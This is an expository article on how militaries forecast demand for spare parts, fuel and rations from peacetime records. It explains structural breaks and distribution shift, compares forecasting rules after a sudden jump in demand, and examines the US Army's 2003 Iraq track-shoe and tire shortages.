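# Demand forecasting models trained on peacetime data and used in war

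## How armed forces forecast demand and why war tests the forecast

Armed forces forecast demand by estimating how much fuel and ammunition, and how many spare parts, their units will use over the coming months or years, early enough to buy them. For a long time planners did this with averages of past orders and tables of expected use. More recently they have turned to machine learning, in which a computer program finds patterns in large sets of records instead of applying a formula that a planner has chosen. Whatever the method, nearly all the records come from peacetime. War changes what units do and therefore what they consume, sometimes within days, so planners then have to forecast demand in conditions that the records do not describe.

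In the United States, much of this work falls to the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys, stores and distributes most of the items that American forces use up, from clothing and fuel to repair parts. The job is hard even in peacetime. According to *Transforming defense logistics planning* (Bella, 2026), an article on the agency's website, 80% of the agency's five million items average zero demands a year, and vendors take more than six months to deliver 70% of the items it keeps in stock.

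### From an order to a delivery

When a mechanic fits a new fuel pump to an army truck, the unit orders a replacement and the supply system records the order. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Supply Chain Materiel Management Procedures* (2018), a manual for stock managers, sets five years of order history as the basic standard and up to fifteen as the advanced one.

A manager first checks whether an item's order history can support a forecast. Suppose units order ten pumps a month on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a month's orders from that average) of five. Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives a coefficient of variation of 50%. The department considers an item forecastable if its coefficient is below 75% and orders arrive in more than about 60% of periods, so the pump easily meets both conditions.

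The manager then cleans the data. The department tells managers to "identify and exclude or adjust atypical data" that might distort the forecast. This is sensible in peacetime, since one unit's bulk order before an exercise is a poor guide to next year's demand. But orders from a past war also look atypical, and a manager who filters them out is left with only peacetime data.

The forecast comes out at ten pumps a month. To turn it into a stock requirement, the manager needs the lead time, which is the time between ordering an item and receiving it. Say it is eight months. The stock level that should trigger a new purchase, the reorder point, is then

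reorder point = expected demand over the lead time + safety level

Expected demand over eight months is 80 pumps. The safety level is a buffer against ordinary variation in demand. The department lets managers set it as high as three standard deviations of lead-time demand, or the lead-time demand itself if that is smaller. If demand varies independently from month to month, the standard deviation over eight months is 5 × √8, or about 14 pumps, so the safety level is at most 42 pumps and the reorder point is at most 80 + 42 = 122.

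When stock on hand and on order falls to 122 pumps, the manager starts a purchase. The quantity balances the cost of placing orders against the cost of holding stock, and normally may not exceed two years of expected demand (240 pumps here), in line with the budget cycle. The budget must also include money for the purchase, and a low forecast tends to produce a low budget request.

Even the recorded lead time can understate how long a full order takes to arrive. The department measures lead time from when stock reaches the reorder point, through the signing of the contract, to delivery. If the contract provides for instalments, the measurement ends at the first significant one, about 10% of the order. A recorded lead time of eight months can therefore mean that only 24 of the 240 pumps arrived in that time.

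### History, planned activity and war reserves

The ten-a-month figure came from past orders alone. Moving averages and exponential smoothing, an average that gives recent months more weight, work this way. The Defense Logistics Agency relies on five such methods, each using the history of a single variable. They forecast poorly even in ordinary years. According to Bella, repeating past demand as the forecast scores 50% on accuracy, three percentage points better than the agency's published forecast. If Bella used the department's standard measure, the errors added up to about half the value of what customers ordered.

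The other family of methods starts from what units intend to do. Planners take a consumption factor, the planned use of an item per unit of activity, and multiply it:

demand = consumption factor × planned activity

If trucks need two pumps per 100,000 miles and drive 500,000 miles a month, the forecast is ten pumps a month. If a war plan calls for 1.5 million miles a month, the forecast rises to 30 before the extra driving begins, while a forecast based only on past orders stays at ten. But the rate of two pumps per 100,000 miles usually comes from past use as well. If heavy loads and broken roads double that rate, the trucks will need 60 pumps a month.

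Under the department's rules, managers may add planned flying hours, sortie rates or ships' steaming hours to a forecast if they can show that these data improve accuracy. In peacetime, when activity is fairly steady from month to month, the data may not improve accuracy much, and a manager could reasonably leave them out, though they would matter most in the month that activity jumped.

Neither kind of forecast shortens the lead time. Armed forces therefore keep war reserves, stock set aside in peacetime to cover demand until industry can raise production. The Department of Defense adds this stock to the reorder point but keeps it small. Its components hold central war reserves only for items that they could not buy and make ready in time, and they rely first on peacetime stocks, training stocks, allied support and commercial suppliers. For units that must last a set period without resupply,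 such as 30 days on deployment, the department tells planners to use the demand they expect where the unit will operate, which may differ from recent demand. This instruction is right, but planners must still estimate consumption in a war that has not happened.

### What a war does to the numbers

Statisticians call a period in which the process that generates the data stays roughly the same a *regime*. A family's grocery bills belong to one regime while the children live at home. A *structural break* is a lasting change in the process that generates a series, as when a factory closes and the café across the road permanently loses its lunch trade. People who work in machine learning usually speak of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, as when a photo-sorting program trained on daylight pictures is given pictures taken at night.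 Peace and high-intensity combat are different regimes. The outbreak of war is a structural break in demand for many items, and the orders that follow are a case of distribution shift for a model trained in peacetime.

Suppose war triples the use of fuel pumps to 30 a month when the depot holds 122 and has none on order. The stock lasts about four months, but a purchase begun on the first day takes eight months to arrive. By then, units have asked for 240 pumps and the depot has issued 122. The depot runs short even though the safety level works as designed, because it was designed to absorb peacetime fluctuations in demand.

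If the manager had bought too many pumps instead, the excess would have tied up money and shelf space. Peacetime managers face this problem all the time. The Defense Logistics Agency's forecasts run 15% too high overall, and Bella objects that this ties up funds in inventory of which the agency already has too much. A shortage of pumps disables trucks, because a pump is an essential item, which the department defines as one whose absence leaves the equipment inoperable. Mechanics can strip parts from other broken trucks and managers can pay suppliers to hurry, but these measures rarely close a gap of several months. US ground forces ran short of parts for tanks and trucks in Iraq in 2003.

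### Where machine learning stands in 2025 and 2026

Armed forces and their suppliers describe many tools as predictive, but do not always make clear whether anyone relies on them yet. *AI to boost efficiency, optimize logistics support* (Reece, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the Defense Logistics Agency had over 55 AI models "in various stages of production, testing and use", in areas that included demand planning.

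The clearest example of a model in use at the agency is one that estimates lead times. Planners trained a random forest, a method that combines the results of many decision trees, on ten years of purchasing history. In March 2025 they used its estimates to reset 165,000 vendor lead times, though they overrode the estimates for some items. Bella calls this the agency's first machine-learning project to drive business decisions. Better estimates of lead times help in both peace and war, provided that suppliers keep delivering as they did in those ten years, which they may not do if every unit orders at once.

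In the same year the agency adjusted its demand plan for some parts for the Bradley, an armoured infantry vehicle, after the Army began sharing its internal consumption data. This gave planners more information and did not depend on machine learning.

The Army already uses Weapon System 360, which applies AI to data on supplies, repair parts and industrial capacity to project how ready a unit will be. Crockett (2026), in *How Army sustainment is shaping the future battlefield*, calls it the Army's authoritative system but does not report how often its projections are right. A handful of Marine units use Manifest, software from Tagup that helps planners decide what to place where. Tagup says the software cut purchasing costs by 25% and materiel handled by 30% in Marine medical logistics, according to Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (August 2026).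 Those figures come from supplying units that were not fighting a major war.

Machine learning for military demand forecasting is still mostly experimental. In July 2025 the Defense Logistics Agency revived a 2019 project that combines several algorithms, including a neural network. The project's published gains are modest and come from simulation. *The Future of Readiness* (Weinerth and Lovato, 2025) describes an Army effort to develop at least ten models on 12 years of supply transactions, a period in which the United States fought no war against another large army. One aim is to forecast demand for long-lead-time parts from "mission and environmental factors", which would let the forecasts account for planned activity.

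In the Pacific, Marine Corps Forces Pacific is testing whether a tool like Manifest, which serves single units, can work for a whole theater. Planners now spend days gathering supply and maintenance data from separate databases. The command wants software to do that in hours and to compare courses of action by their effect on readiness, cost and risk. As described, the trial is mainly about speed. Marine aviation is at an earlier stage. Its prototypes had produced two "notional" packages of F-35 parts by April 2026, and a tool to predict part failures was due at one base in Arizona that summer, according to DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps prototyping AI tools for aviation supply, predictive maintenance* (2026). Lt. Gen. William Swan, who heads Marine aviation, said a probability of about 90% would be good enough.

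In June 2026, the company DEFCON AI announced a five-year, $115 million prototype agreement for Marine Corps logistics. Defense Daily's *DIU, DoD Partners Make Awards For Proactive Logistics Decision Support Tools* covers awards to two other firms for similar work.

Some of the boldest claims about military forecasting have no published results behind them. Charles Hamilton, a retired general who led Army Materiel Command, wrote in Defense One's *The future of military logistics is predictive* in February 2025 that data from the war in Ukraine had helped validate the command's predictive models, but he gave no figures. The U.S. Army's *NGC2 at the Tactical Edge*, about a new command system, gives an example of a message a commander might one day see: "At current consumption rates, Bravo Company will need resupply in 18 hours". The estimate holds only while the company keeps doing what it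 is doing now. *Predictive Logistics as a Strategic Imperative for Operational Advantage* (Solis, 2026) describes accurate Army forecasting models in the past tense, but it is written as if from 2035. The Army Applications Laboratory (2026), which looks for new technology for the Army, wrote in a call to industry that May that slow manual reporting leaves logistics units "unable to conduct predictive sustainment".

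Like these statements, the argument about China is unproven, although it points the other way. *Good in principle, but China’s new military AI logistics are themselves targets* (2026), an article in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian policy institute, claims that China's predictive logistics models depend on large volumes of stable peacetime data and that combat would create conditions they were not designed for. The article presents no data on the models themselves, but it notes that China has not fought a war since 1979 and that most of its large exercises still assume reliable communications. The claim is plausible, partly because the problem is not peculiar to China. The American agency's five standard methods also rely entirely on past data.

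Hamilton hopes that better prediction will let the Army replace large "just in case" stockpiles with smaller, more precise ones. Under Defense Department rules, safety stocks should already shrink as demand fluctuates less. If a model predicts peacetime orders well, managers have reason to hold less stock, and a unit then enters a war with less to cover the model's first large error.

War raises the questions of whether the forecast will fail, by how much, and whether anyone would know beforehand. The usual check is a *backtest*, in which a model forecasts past periods that were withheld from its training. Many models also give a *prediction interval*, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. A 90% interval, for example, should contain the outcome nine times in ten. The share of outcomes that fall inside the interval is its coverage. Both checks depend on the periods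 tested. If five years of orders include no war, a model can pass a backtest with good coverage without having been tested on wartime demand.

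## What a sudden change in demand does to a model fitted to the past

Suppose units order an average of 100 of some part per month in peacetime, and war immediately raises the average to 500 and keeps it there. Statisticians call a lasting change in the average of a series a *location shift*. This example leaves out most of what makes wartime demand hard to forecast, since nobody rations the part, the records are complete, and the new average never changes. Even so, a forecaster who uses only past orders may need months or years to catch up.

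### Three forecasts of the same jump

Take a forecaster who averages the last 24 months. After k months of war, the average covers k months at 500 and 24 − k months at 100, so

forecast = (500k + 100 × (24 − k)) / 24 = 100 + 400k/24

After six months of war the forecast is 200, two-fifths of the actual demand of 500. It reaches 500 only after two years, when the average no longer includes any months of peace.

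Exponential smoothing moves faster. With a weight of 0.2, the forecaster adds 20% of the latest month's demand to 80% of the old forecast. Each month of war therefore closes a fifth of the remaining gap. The gap starts at 400, so after k months

forecast = 500 − 400 × 0.8^k

which is about 395 after six months. A forecaster who simply repeats the last observed value misses the first month of war and is right on average from then on.

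| Months of war so far | 24-month average | Exponential smoothing, weight 0.2 | Last observed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 117 | 180 | 500 |
| 3 | 150 | 295 | 500 |
| 6 | 200 | 395 | 500 |
| 12 | 300 | 473 | 500 |
| 24 | 500 | 498 | 500 |

The monthly shortfalls add up to 5,000 parts with the 24-month average, 2,000 with smoothing and 400 with the last value. All three totals include the same first 400 parts.

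Forecasts that react quickly to change are less accurate when demand is stable. Suppose that peacetime orders vary randomly and independently around 100, with variance σ². Even a forecast that used the true average would have an error variance of σ², because next month's orders are random. A forecast that estimates the average from past orders adds the variance of that estimate. Averaging 24 months adds σ²/24, for a total of about 1.04σ². Exponential smoothing with weight w adds w/(2 − w) times σ², which is σ²/9 at w = 0.2, for a total of about 1.11σ². Using last month's figure adds σ², for a total of 2σ².

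The extra error from a forecast that reacts faster to a jump grows with the lead time. Suppose the lead time is eight months, as for the fuel pump, and monthly orders have a standard deviation of 20. The planner multiplies the monthly forecast by eight, which also multiplies its noise by eight. The error in the eight-month total then has a standard deviation of about 65 with the long average, 78 with smoothing and 170 with the last value. A manager who sets safety stock in proportion to that error needs 2.6 times as much with the last value as with the long average. The long average therefore does best in a backtest on peacetime orders, although it is the slowest of the three to adjust after the jump.

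### Why the error can last

The 24-month average does at least arrive at 500 in the end. Many more elaborate models never do, because they contain a fixed estimate of the long-run average and forecast a return to it. Imagine a model, fitted in peacetime, in which demand closes a fifth of its distance from 100 every month:

next month = this month + 0.2 × (100 − this month)

Suppose a model fitted to peacetime data predicts that demand will close a fifth of the gap to its long-run average of 100 each month. After a busy month of 120 it forecasts 116, which is sensible in peacetime. If war raises the long-run average to 500, demand climbs by a fifth of the remaining distance each month. When demand has reached 300, the next month brings 340 on average, but the model forecasts 260. Hendry (2004), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-Correction Models*, notes that forecasts tend to move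 in the opposite direction to the data after such a shift.

Once demand settles at 500, the model forecasts 420 every month, an error of 80. This error equals the model's speed of return (0.2) times the shift in the average (400). *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) derives this result in general form. The error does not shrink as long as the old average stays in the formula. With an eight-month lead time, the model forecasts 100 + 400 × 0.8^8, or about 167, an error of about 333.

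Clements and Hendry trace forecast errors to seven sources: shifts in average levels, changes in other coefficients, past mistakes in modelling either of these, bad data, imprecise estimates and chance. For each source, they ask whether the errors average out to zero. They conclude that shifts in average levels are the main cause of systematic forecast failure, and that changes in other coefficients often do little harm.

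Suppose average demand stays at 100, but demand now closes four-fifths of its gap to that average each month, while the model is still fitted to one-fifth. After a month of 120, the model's forecast is 116 and demand averages 104. After a month of 80, the forecast is 84 and demand averages 96. The forecast is 12 too high in the first case and 12 too low in the second, so the errors cancel over time, and forecasts become less precise but not biased.

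This reassurance does not apply to forecasts built on planned activity. Trucks never average zero miles, so any change in the consumption factor also changes average demand, and the resulting errors do not cancel.

A change in how strongly one month's demand depends on the last can also move the average. Suppose demand equals a constant c plus r times the previous month's demand, which gives a long-run average of c/(1 − r). With c = 20 and r = 0.8, the average is 100. Raising c to 100 moves it to 500, and so does raising r to 0.96 instead. *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2024) calls the change in c a direct shift and the change in r an induced one. After a year, demand averages 473 if c changed but only 255 if r changed, with most of the rise still to come.

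Castle and colleagues came to the distinction through a puzzle in forecasts of monthly British GDP. A simple model with one lag fitted 2020 very badly, because the COVID-19 lockdowns caused the largest fall on record, yet it forecast January 2021 to June 2022 well. When they added seven terms to capture the lockdown's shifts, the fit to 2020 improved greatly but the forecasts became far worse. They explain that ignoring the shifts had pushed the estimate of r close to 1, which accidentally made the simple model react quickly, since a model with r near 1 almost repeats the last observed value. Forecasts after induced shifts improved when the added terms could change r as well as the constant, but only once the shifts were in the data. Military planners therefore have reason not to judge a model by how closely it reproduces a past war.

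### Devices that adapt after the jump

If the trouble is an old average inside the model, one answer is to remove it. Subtract last month's equation from this month's and the long-run average cancels:

next month's change = 0.8 × this month's change

Demand rises by 80 in the first month of war, from 100 to 180. The forecast for the second month adds 80% of that rise, or 64, to give 244. This is exactly what demand will average that month, although the formula does not include the old long-run level of 100 or the new one of 500. Economists call this differencing. For series that grow over time, Clements and Hendry also study a cruder version that needs no model and assumes the next change will equal the last one. For demand that varies around a fixed level, the equivalent is to repeat the last observed value.

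They explain that such a crude rule can beat a careful model because the latest observation already reflects every influence on demand, including those the forecaster left out or never knew about. A depot manager can benefit from the rule without understanding why orders for a part have risen. The drawback is again noise, since differencing doubles the contribution of random monthly variation to the error variance.

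Intercept correction has a similar effect and lets the forecaster keep the original model. The forecaster adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. If the model forecast 420, units ordered 500, and the model forecasts 420 again, the corrected forecast is 420 + 80 = 500. Adding the full error gives the same numbers as differencing the model. But if the 80 came from one unit's bulk order, the correction adds a one-time order to the next month's forecast. Averaging several recent errors makes the correction steadier but slower to adjust.

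Neither device helps when the break comes after the forecast is made. Clements and Hendry acknowledge this, writing that their differenced rule "closely tracks outcomes after the event". That may be enough for a central bank that issues a new forecast every quarter, but a buyer of spare parts, like the fuel-pump manager, has to rely on an old forecast for a whole lead time.

### An experiment with identical series

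In real data it is hard to tell how much of a bad forecast comes from a break, because nobody can observe the same series without it. In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by generating artificial monthly series of 144 observations, 300 at a time. They then copied each series and shifted the copy, from a chosen month on, by three times the series' typical standard deviation. Any extra error on the copy must come from the shift.

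Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions. Seasonal Naive repeats the figure from the same month a year earlier. AutoETS automatically selects a form of exponential smoothing and fits it to the whole history. The NHITS model used here is a small neural network whose only input is the latest 18 months of that history. The error measure is each method's average miss relative to the average miss of a year-ago forecast over the series' history, so lower is better.

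| When the shift happens | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 36 months before the forecast | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 18 months before | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| 6 months before | 2.15 | 0.96 | 2.11 |
| 1 month before | 2.63 | 2.25 | 2.62 |
| 6 months into the forecast period | 2.15 | 2.09 | 2.05 |

Without a shift, the neural network was the most accurate. With a shift six months before the forecast, its error almost tripled, while AutoETS's error rose by about a fifth. Six months is long enough for exponential smoothing to adjust to most of the change in level (it closed 74% of the gap in the worked example), but the network's input still included twelve months from before the shift and six from after it. The NHITS result at 18 months is uncertain because it varied widely between runs.

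When the shift fell inside the forecast period, the three errors were nearly equal, so the choice of method made almost no difference. The errors were a little lower than for a shift one month earlier because demand was still at the old level for the first few months of the forecast.

Sprangers and colleagues, who work for Nixtla, the company that develops the software, say they expected these results. The pattern follows from how much history each method uses, but the sizes are specific to the set-up. A shift of three standard deviations is small compared with the jump from 100 to 500, which is 20 standard deviations if monthly noise has a standard deviation of 20. The experiment also did not cover large pretrained forecasting models, which have learned from many other series.

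### How much history to keep

It seems natural to throw away the peacetime data once war has begun. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that this is not always best. Old data bias the estimate towards the old regime, but they also make it less noisy. For a simple average over some months from before the break and some from after it,

expected squared error of the estimate = (share of old months × size of jump)² + σ²/number of months

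Next month's own noise comes on top, whatever the window.

With six months of war data and a standard deviation of 20, an estimate from the war months alone has an expected squared error of 400/6, or 67. Adding one month of peace data raises the error to about 3,300, because one month in seven at the old level lowers the estimate by 57 parts. If demand had risen only from 100 to 110, adding three months of peace data would have lowered the error from 67 to 56. In this set-up, the old data reduce the error only if the jump is smaller than about 22 parts, roughly one standard deviation of the monthly noise.

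Pesaran and Timmermann prove a version of this for regression models, under the simplifying assumption that the explanatory variables are independent of the random shocks to the outcome. It is better to keep more old data when the break is small, when the noise increases at the break and when few new observations exist. In war, the jump in demand may be large, which favours dropping old data, but wartime orders are likely to be noisier and there are few of them, which favours keeping it. In the example, the jump far outweighs the other two factors. Even if the standard deviation rose to 100 in wartime, including one month of peacetime data would still raise the expected squared error from about 1,700 to 4,500.

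In practice a forecaster doesn't know the size of a break and often doesn't know its date. For large, clear breaks, Pesaran and Timmermann suggest trying several starting points for the data and keeping the one that would have forecast the most recent months best. For smaller breaks, they suggest combining forecasts from data windows of many lengths. Both approaches need recent months for scoring the candidates, in addition to the data used to fit the model. Pesaran and Timmermann advise at least two or three observations for every coefficient, so a model with ten coefficients needs at least 20 to 30 months of data from after the break before a forecaster can drop the peacetime records.

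### Testing for a break

Statistical tests can tell a forecaster whether a break has occurred and roughly when. The oldest is the Chow test of 1960, for a date that the analyst names in advance. The analyst fits one model to all T observations and adds up the squared errors (S_all), then fits separate models before and after the date and adds up theirs (S_split). Two models always fit at least as well as one. The test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

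F = [(S_all − S_split)/p] / [S_split/(T − 2p)]

where p is the number of coefficients in the model. Take 54 months of peace at 100 and six of war at 500, with a standard deviation of 20 and an average as the only coefficient. F comes to about 2,160, against a threshold of about 4 at the usual 5% level. One month of war would already give nearly 400.

Smaller shifts take longer to find. If demand rose from 100 to 120 in a 60-month record, the Chow test would need four or five months of new data for an even chance of passing the threshold, even with the date of the change given. A war has a known starting date, but demand for a particular part may change weeks before the fighting starts or months after.

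When the date is unknown, the analyst can compute F for every possible date and take the largest value. Quandt proposed this in 1960, but the largest of many noisy statistics is often high by luck, so the ordinary threshold produces too many false alarms. Andrews worked out in 1993 how the maximum behaves when there is no break, according to the guide to EViews, an econometrics program. The corrected thresholds are much higher. In *Structural Breaks*, a set of lecture slides by Hansen (2012), the statistic for a model with seven coefficients is 27 and the 1% threshold is 26.72. The threshold would have been about 18.5 if the date had been chosen in advance. For the rise from 100 to 120, not knowing the date lengthens the wait to detect it from four or five months to about eleven.

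Bai and Perron extended the method to several breaks at unknown dates. For a given number of breaks, the analyst chooses the dates that minimize the sum of squared errors. To decide the number of breaks, the analyst starts with one, tests each resulting segment for another, and continues until no test finds more. Trying every combination of dates would soon become impractical, so *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) provides an algorithm whose number of operations grows only with the square of the number of observations.

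All of these tests need data from both sides of the break, and the standard versions search only the middle of the record. Hidalgo and Seo note in *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* that most research assumes the break is not near either end. Analysts commonly exclude 15% of the observations at each end from the search. The Defense Department's basic standard is five years of orders, so this excludes the latest nine months, which are the ones that matter in a new war. Hidalgo and Seo offer tests that work wherever the break lies, but these also need observations from after it.

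Other tests check a model's forecasts instead of its coefficients. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews tests for *forecast breakdown*, where a model's forecasts become significantly worse than its fit to past data would suggest. One version divides the forecast period into blocks and looks for a sudden change in the errors between neighbouring blocks. Forecast tests are more relevant to a logistics staff, since a break in a coefficient may not affect the forecast. But they can detect a breakdown only after the model has made bad forecasts. Checking each observation as it arrives can shorten this delay but cannot remove it.

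### What past data can guarantee

As long as the process that generates demand stays the same, the expected value of demand, given what the forecaster knows, is right on average, and no other forecast from the same information has a smaller average squared error. This holds even when the information is incomplete. Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, argues that these theorems lose their relevance once average levels can shift without warning.

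No method can reliably forecast wartime demand from peacetime records alone. Two armies could have identical peacetime records, both averaging 100 parts a month, and then go to war. Demand could jump to 500 in one army and fall to 50 in the other, because there the part belongs to equipment that stays at home. Any method that uses only the records must give both armies the same forecast, so it must miss by at least 225 parts a month for one of them. A larger model or a longer peacetime record does not change this.

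Prediction intervals have the same weakness. With monthly noise of 20, a 90% interval around the 24-month average runs from about 66 to 134 in peacetime. In the first month of war, demand will almost certainly fall outside it. If the planner keeps the interval's width fixed, its upper end does not reach 500 until the 22nd month.

If demand jumps once and then stays at its new level, a forecast that repeats the last month's demand is right on average after one month, and a 24-month average is right on average after 24, whatever the size of the jump. But if demand keeps shifting, as when a war moves from air strikes to a ground offensive, a method that adjusts slowly may never catch up.

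Outside information can also help a forecaster before the break. Pesaran and Timmermann's results assume that no break happens in the period being forecast, and they note that otherwise the best forecast would have to account for where the new coefficients might come from. For a military planner, that means a range of plausible wartime demand. A planner who believes demand will lie between 300 and 600 can plan for 450 and, if the range is right, be wrong by at most 150. The range has to come from earlier wars, equipment trials or judgement, because peacetime orders do not contain it.

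## Parts for tanks and trucks in Iraq, 2003

Before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, its army based most of its estimates of how many parts a war would consume on peacetime records. *Defense Inventory* (2001), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Army wanted a war reserve of $3.3 billion of spare parts for two large wars at nearly the same time. For about 85% of that requirement, the Army was still using old consumption factors that reflected peacetime use.

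The Army had said in 1998 that it would switch to new factors meant to reflect wartime use. When consultants tried these on a sample of parts, the requirement for aviation parts rose from $78 million to $160 million, while that for all other parts fell from $531 million to $218 million. A separate, limited test on the Abrams, the Army's main tank, cut the requirement for its parts by more than half. If the new factors were right, the old ones were too low for aircraft and too high for much of the rest, so no single wartime multiplier could have corrected them.

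The new factors were estimates too, and the Army set up a team to validate them. The team met for three days in May 2001 but never finished, so GAO closed its recommendation that the Army use better factors, marking it "not implemented". The Army also had not run its war reserve model since 1999. Officials at Army Materiel Command, which ran the model, said that headquarters had not sent the planning guidance they needed, but another Army official then gave the auditors copies of that guidance.

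### How the Army forecast demand for the invasion

GAO's *Defense Logistics* (2005) is the fullest public account of what happened next. The auditors chose nine items that earlier reports had described as possibly short, then traced demand, stock, production and funding for each. Seven of the nine ran short at some point between October 2002 and September 2004. Because the auditors chose items already suspected of being short, the audit is useful evidence of how forecasts failed but does not show what share of all parts ran short. The director of RAND Arroyo Center, which the Army funds, wrote in its *Annual Report 2004* (2004) that war reserves and the supply chain each "generally met the needs" of units in combat, though both had problems.

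The Army normally forecast demand for spare parts with a computer model that averaged the previous 24 months of demand, the slowest to respond to change of the three rules compared in the previous section. An Army regulation called for a model that could switch to a wartime method, but officials told GAO that the Army's model could not. Army Materiel Command therefore asked its item managers, the staff who buy and stock particular parts, to forecast from experience.

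Managers could estimate from experience roughly how fast a part wears out, but not how many vehicles would go to Iraq, how far they would drive or for how long. Army headquarters gave Army Materiel Command no formal guidance on how large the force would be or how long the war would last. The command gathered some anecdotal information in November 2002, but little of it reached the Tank-automotive and Armaments Command (TACOM), which bought parts for vehicles. TACOM's managers used past demand instead, including records from the 1991 Gulf War and from Bosnia.

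Better access to the plans would have been of limited help because the plans kept changing. The Department of Defense told the auditors that the force in its planning models had switched between wheeled and tracked vehicles several times.

### Track shoes and tires

The clearest failure concerned track shoes, the metal segments that make up a tank's track. An Abrams has 156 and a Bradley has 166. The shoes wear out with distance, and faster on bad roads and in desert heat. During the main combat phase, crews used these vehicles as much as they would in three years of high-intensity training.

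| Item and month in 2003 | Monthly forecast | Actual worldwide demand | Demand ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrams track shoes, April | 11,125 | 23,462 | 2.1 |
| Abrams track shoes, May | 11,125 | 55,313 | 5.0 |
| Bradley track shoes, April | 12,787 | 20,678 | 1.6 |
| Bradley track shoes, May | 12,787 | 55,875 | 4.4 |
| 5-ton truck tires, April | 1,497 | 4,800 | 3.2 |
| Humvee tires, June | 5,800 | 15,224 | 2.6 |

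The track-shoe forecasts date from March 2003. Manufacturers needed four to six months to make and deliver shoes. To meet demand that summer, TACOM would have had to sign contracts in about October 2002, so a correct forecast in April would have come too late.

These numbers are uncertain. GAO judged TACOM's main track-shoe records too unreliable to use, so it relied on status reports that TACOM had sent to its superiors, which drew on information from units in the field, and checked them against classified data. The figures also count orders rather than worn-out shoes. Marine units that could not see the status of their orders submitted many duplicates, and if Army units did the same, the May figures overstate what the vehicles needed. The auditors do not say whether units submitted duplicate orders for track shoes.

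On June 11, 2003, the 3rd Infantry Division reported that a lack of parts had left 111 of its 185 Abrams tanks and 159 of its 237 Bradleys unable to perform their missions. Unit officials blamed the state of the Bradleys almost entirely on a shortage of track shoes. The division also abandoned equipment for lack of tires. The 4th Infantry Division reported tire shortages too, but said they had not affected its mission.

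Readiness records did not always show the problem. In July 2003 the 4th Infantry Division's battalions reported about 84% of their Bradleys as mission capable, but a report the division prepared the following year put the figure at 32%. Army-wide measures could also look good despite shortages. According to GAO's *Defense Inventory* (June 2003), which mostly concerned the years before the invasion, the Army generally met its goal of having parts available 85% of the time when units asked for them, but it was still short of parts critical to readiness. A forecasting model could likewise score well on average across thousands of items while forecasting demand for the critical ones badly.

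War reserves did little to cover the gap. In March 2003 the Army had 5,623 Abrams track shoes in reserve, slightly more than its requirement of 5,230. That was enough to fit new tracks to 36 tanks, but the 3rd Infantry Division alone had begun the war with 252. At April's rate of demand, the reserve would have lasted about a week. The reserve was supposed to hold 259 tires for 5-ton trucks but had 16, too few for three trucks.

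### What other forecasting rules would have given

A rough calculation shows how little the Army's standard model would have helped. Suppose that demand for Abrams shoes had been steady at 11,125 a month until the end of March 2003. That number was itself a forecast by TACOM's managers, not a record of past orders, so the calculation is only an illustration. After the orders of April and May, the 24-month average would have been

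(22 × 11,125 + 23,462 + 55,313) / 24 ≈ 13,480

against actual demand of 55,313 in May. A 2003 study of the track-shoe shortage by the consulting firm Accenture also blamed the 24-month average.

Some managers shortened the averaging period during the war. The Department of Defense told GAO that Army Materiel Command had cut it to 12 months and even to 6. In the same illustration, a 6-month average gives about 20,500 shoes, still well under half of May's demand.

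In June 2003, TACOM's tire managers switched from a 12-month average of demand to a 30-day one. This let them justify buying more tires, and by TACOM's account stocks built up faster. But tires took three to six months to arrive, so an order placed in June would have come between September and December. Unfilled orders peaked in September for Humvee tires and in October for 5-ton truck tires, which fits that timing, although the Army was also trying to speed up funding and shipping.

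The Army had a wartime multiplier as well. In its reply to the audit, the Department of Defense wrote that managers, drawing on records from the 1991 Gulf War, had expected monthly demand for most repair parts to triple and had set one of their forecasting systems accordingly. The department conceded that this multiplier was too low for Iraq, where some equipment was used at up to 12 times its peacetime rate.

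It is unclear whether the multiplier was ever applied to the track-shoe forecast. That forecast was 11,125 a month, only about a tenth above the 10,000 that Goodyear, the only maker of Abrams track shoes, normally produced in peacetime. Tripling it would have given 33,375, or 60% of May's demand. Units ordered 1,189 tires for 5-ton trucks in April 2002, and tripling that gives 3,567, about three-quarters of demand a year later. A crude multiplier from an earlier war would have come closer to demand than any long average of recent orders, but would still have fallen well short.

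### Forecasts that started from the plan

The Marine Corps forecast demand differently. Before deploying, the headquarters of the 1st Marine Expeditionary Force gave its operational plans to the units that would carry them out. The units used the number of people, the distance, the number of days and past supply data to estimate what they needed, and higher headquarters reviewed their estimates.

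Afterwards the Marines compared their list with what units had asked for in the first 90 days. Units had needed 88% of the types of repairable items on the list and 62% of the types of consumable items. The other 38% of consumable types were unnecessary, and any that the Marines shipped took up space in an overloaded distribution system.

These percentages are encouraging, but they measure only part of a forecast's accuracy. The Marines had not checked quantities, so a forecast of ten of an item would have counted as a success even if units had needed 500. The percentages also cover only the items on the list, so they leave out anything units needed that planners had not thought of. Because the Army published no equivalent figure, the audit cannot show that the Marines forecast better than the Army.

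The plan-based forecast for rations missed largely because the plan was wrong. The Defense Logistics Agency, unlike the Army, had a model that could forecast for military operations. It forecast demand of 996,556 cases of Meals Ready-to-Eat for March 2003, but actual demand was 1,810,800. The forecast had assumed 50,000 people in the theater over a 30-day period in which 100,000 deployed. The agency's forecasts for the other months were accurate. Ration consumption per person is fairly predictable, so the error in the number of troops explains most of the miss. For track shoes, both the distance driven and the wear per mile were uncertain.

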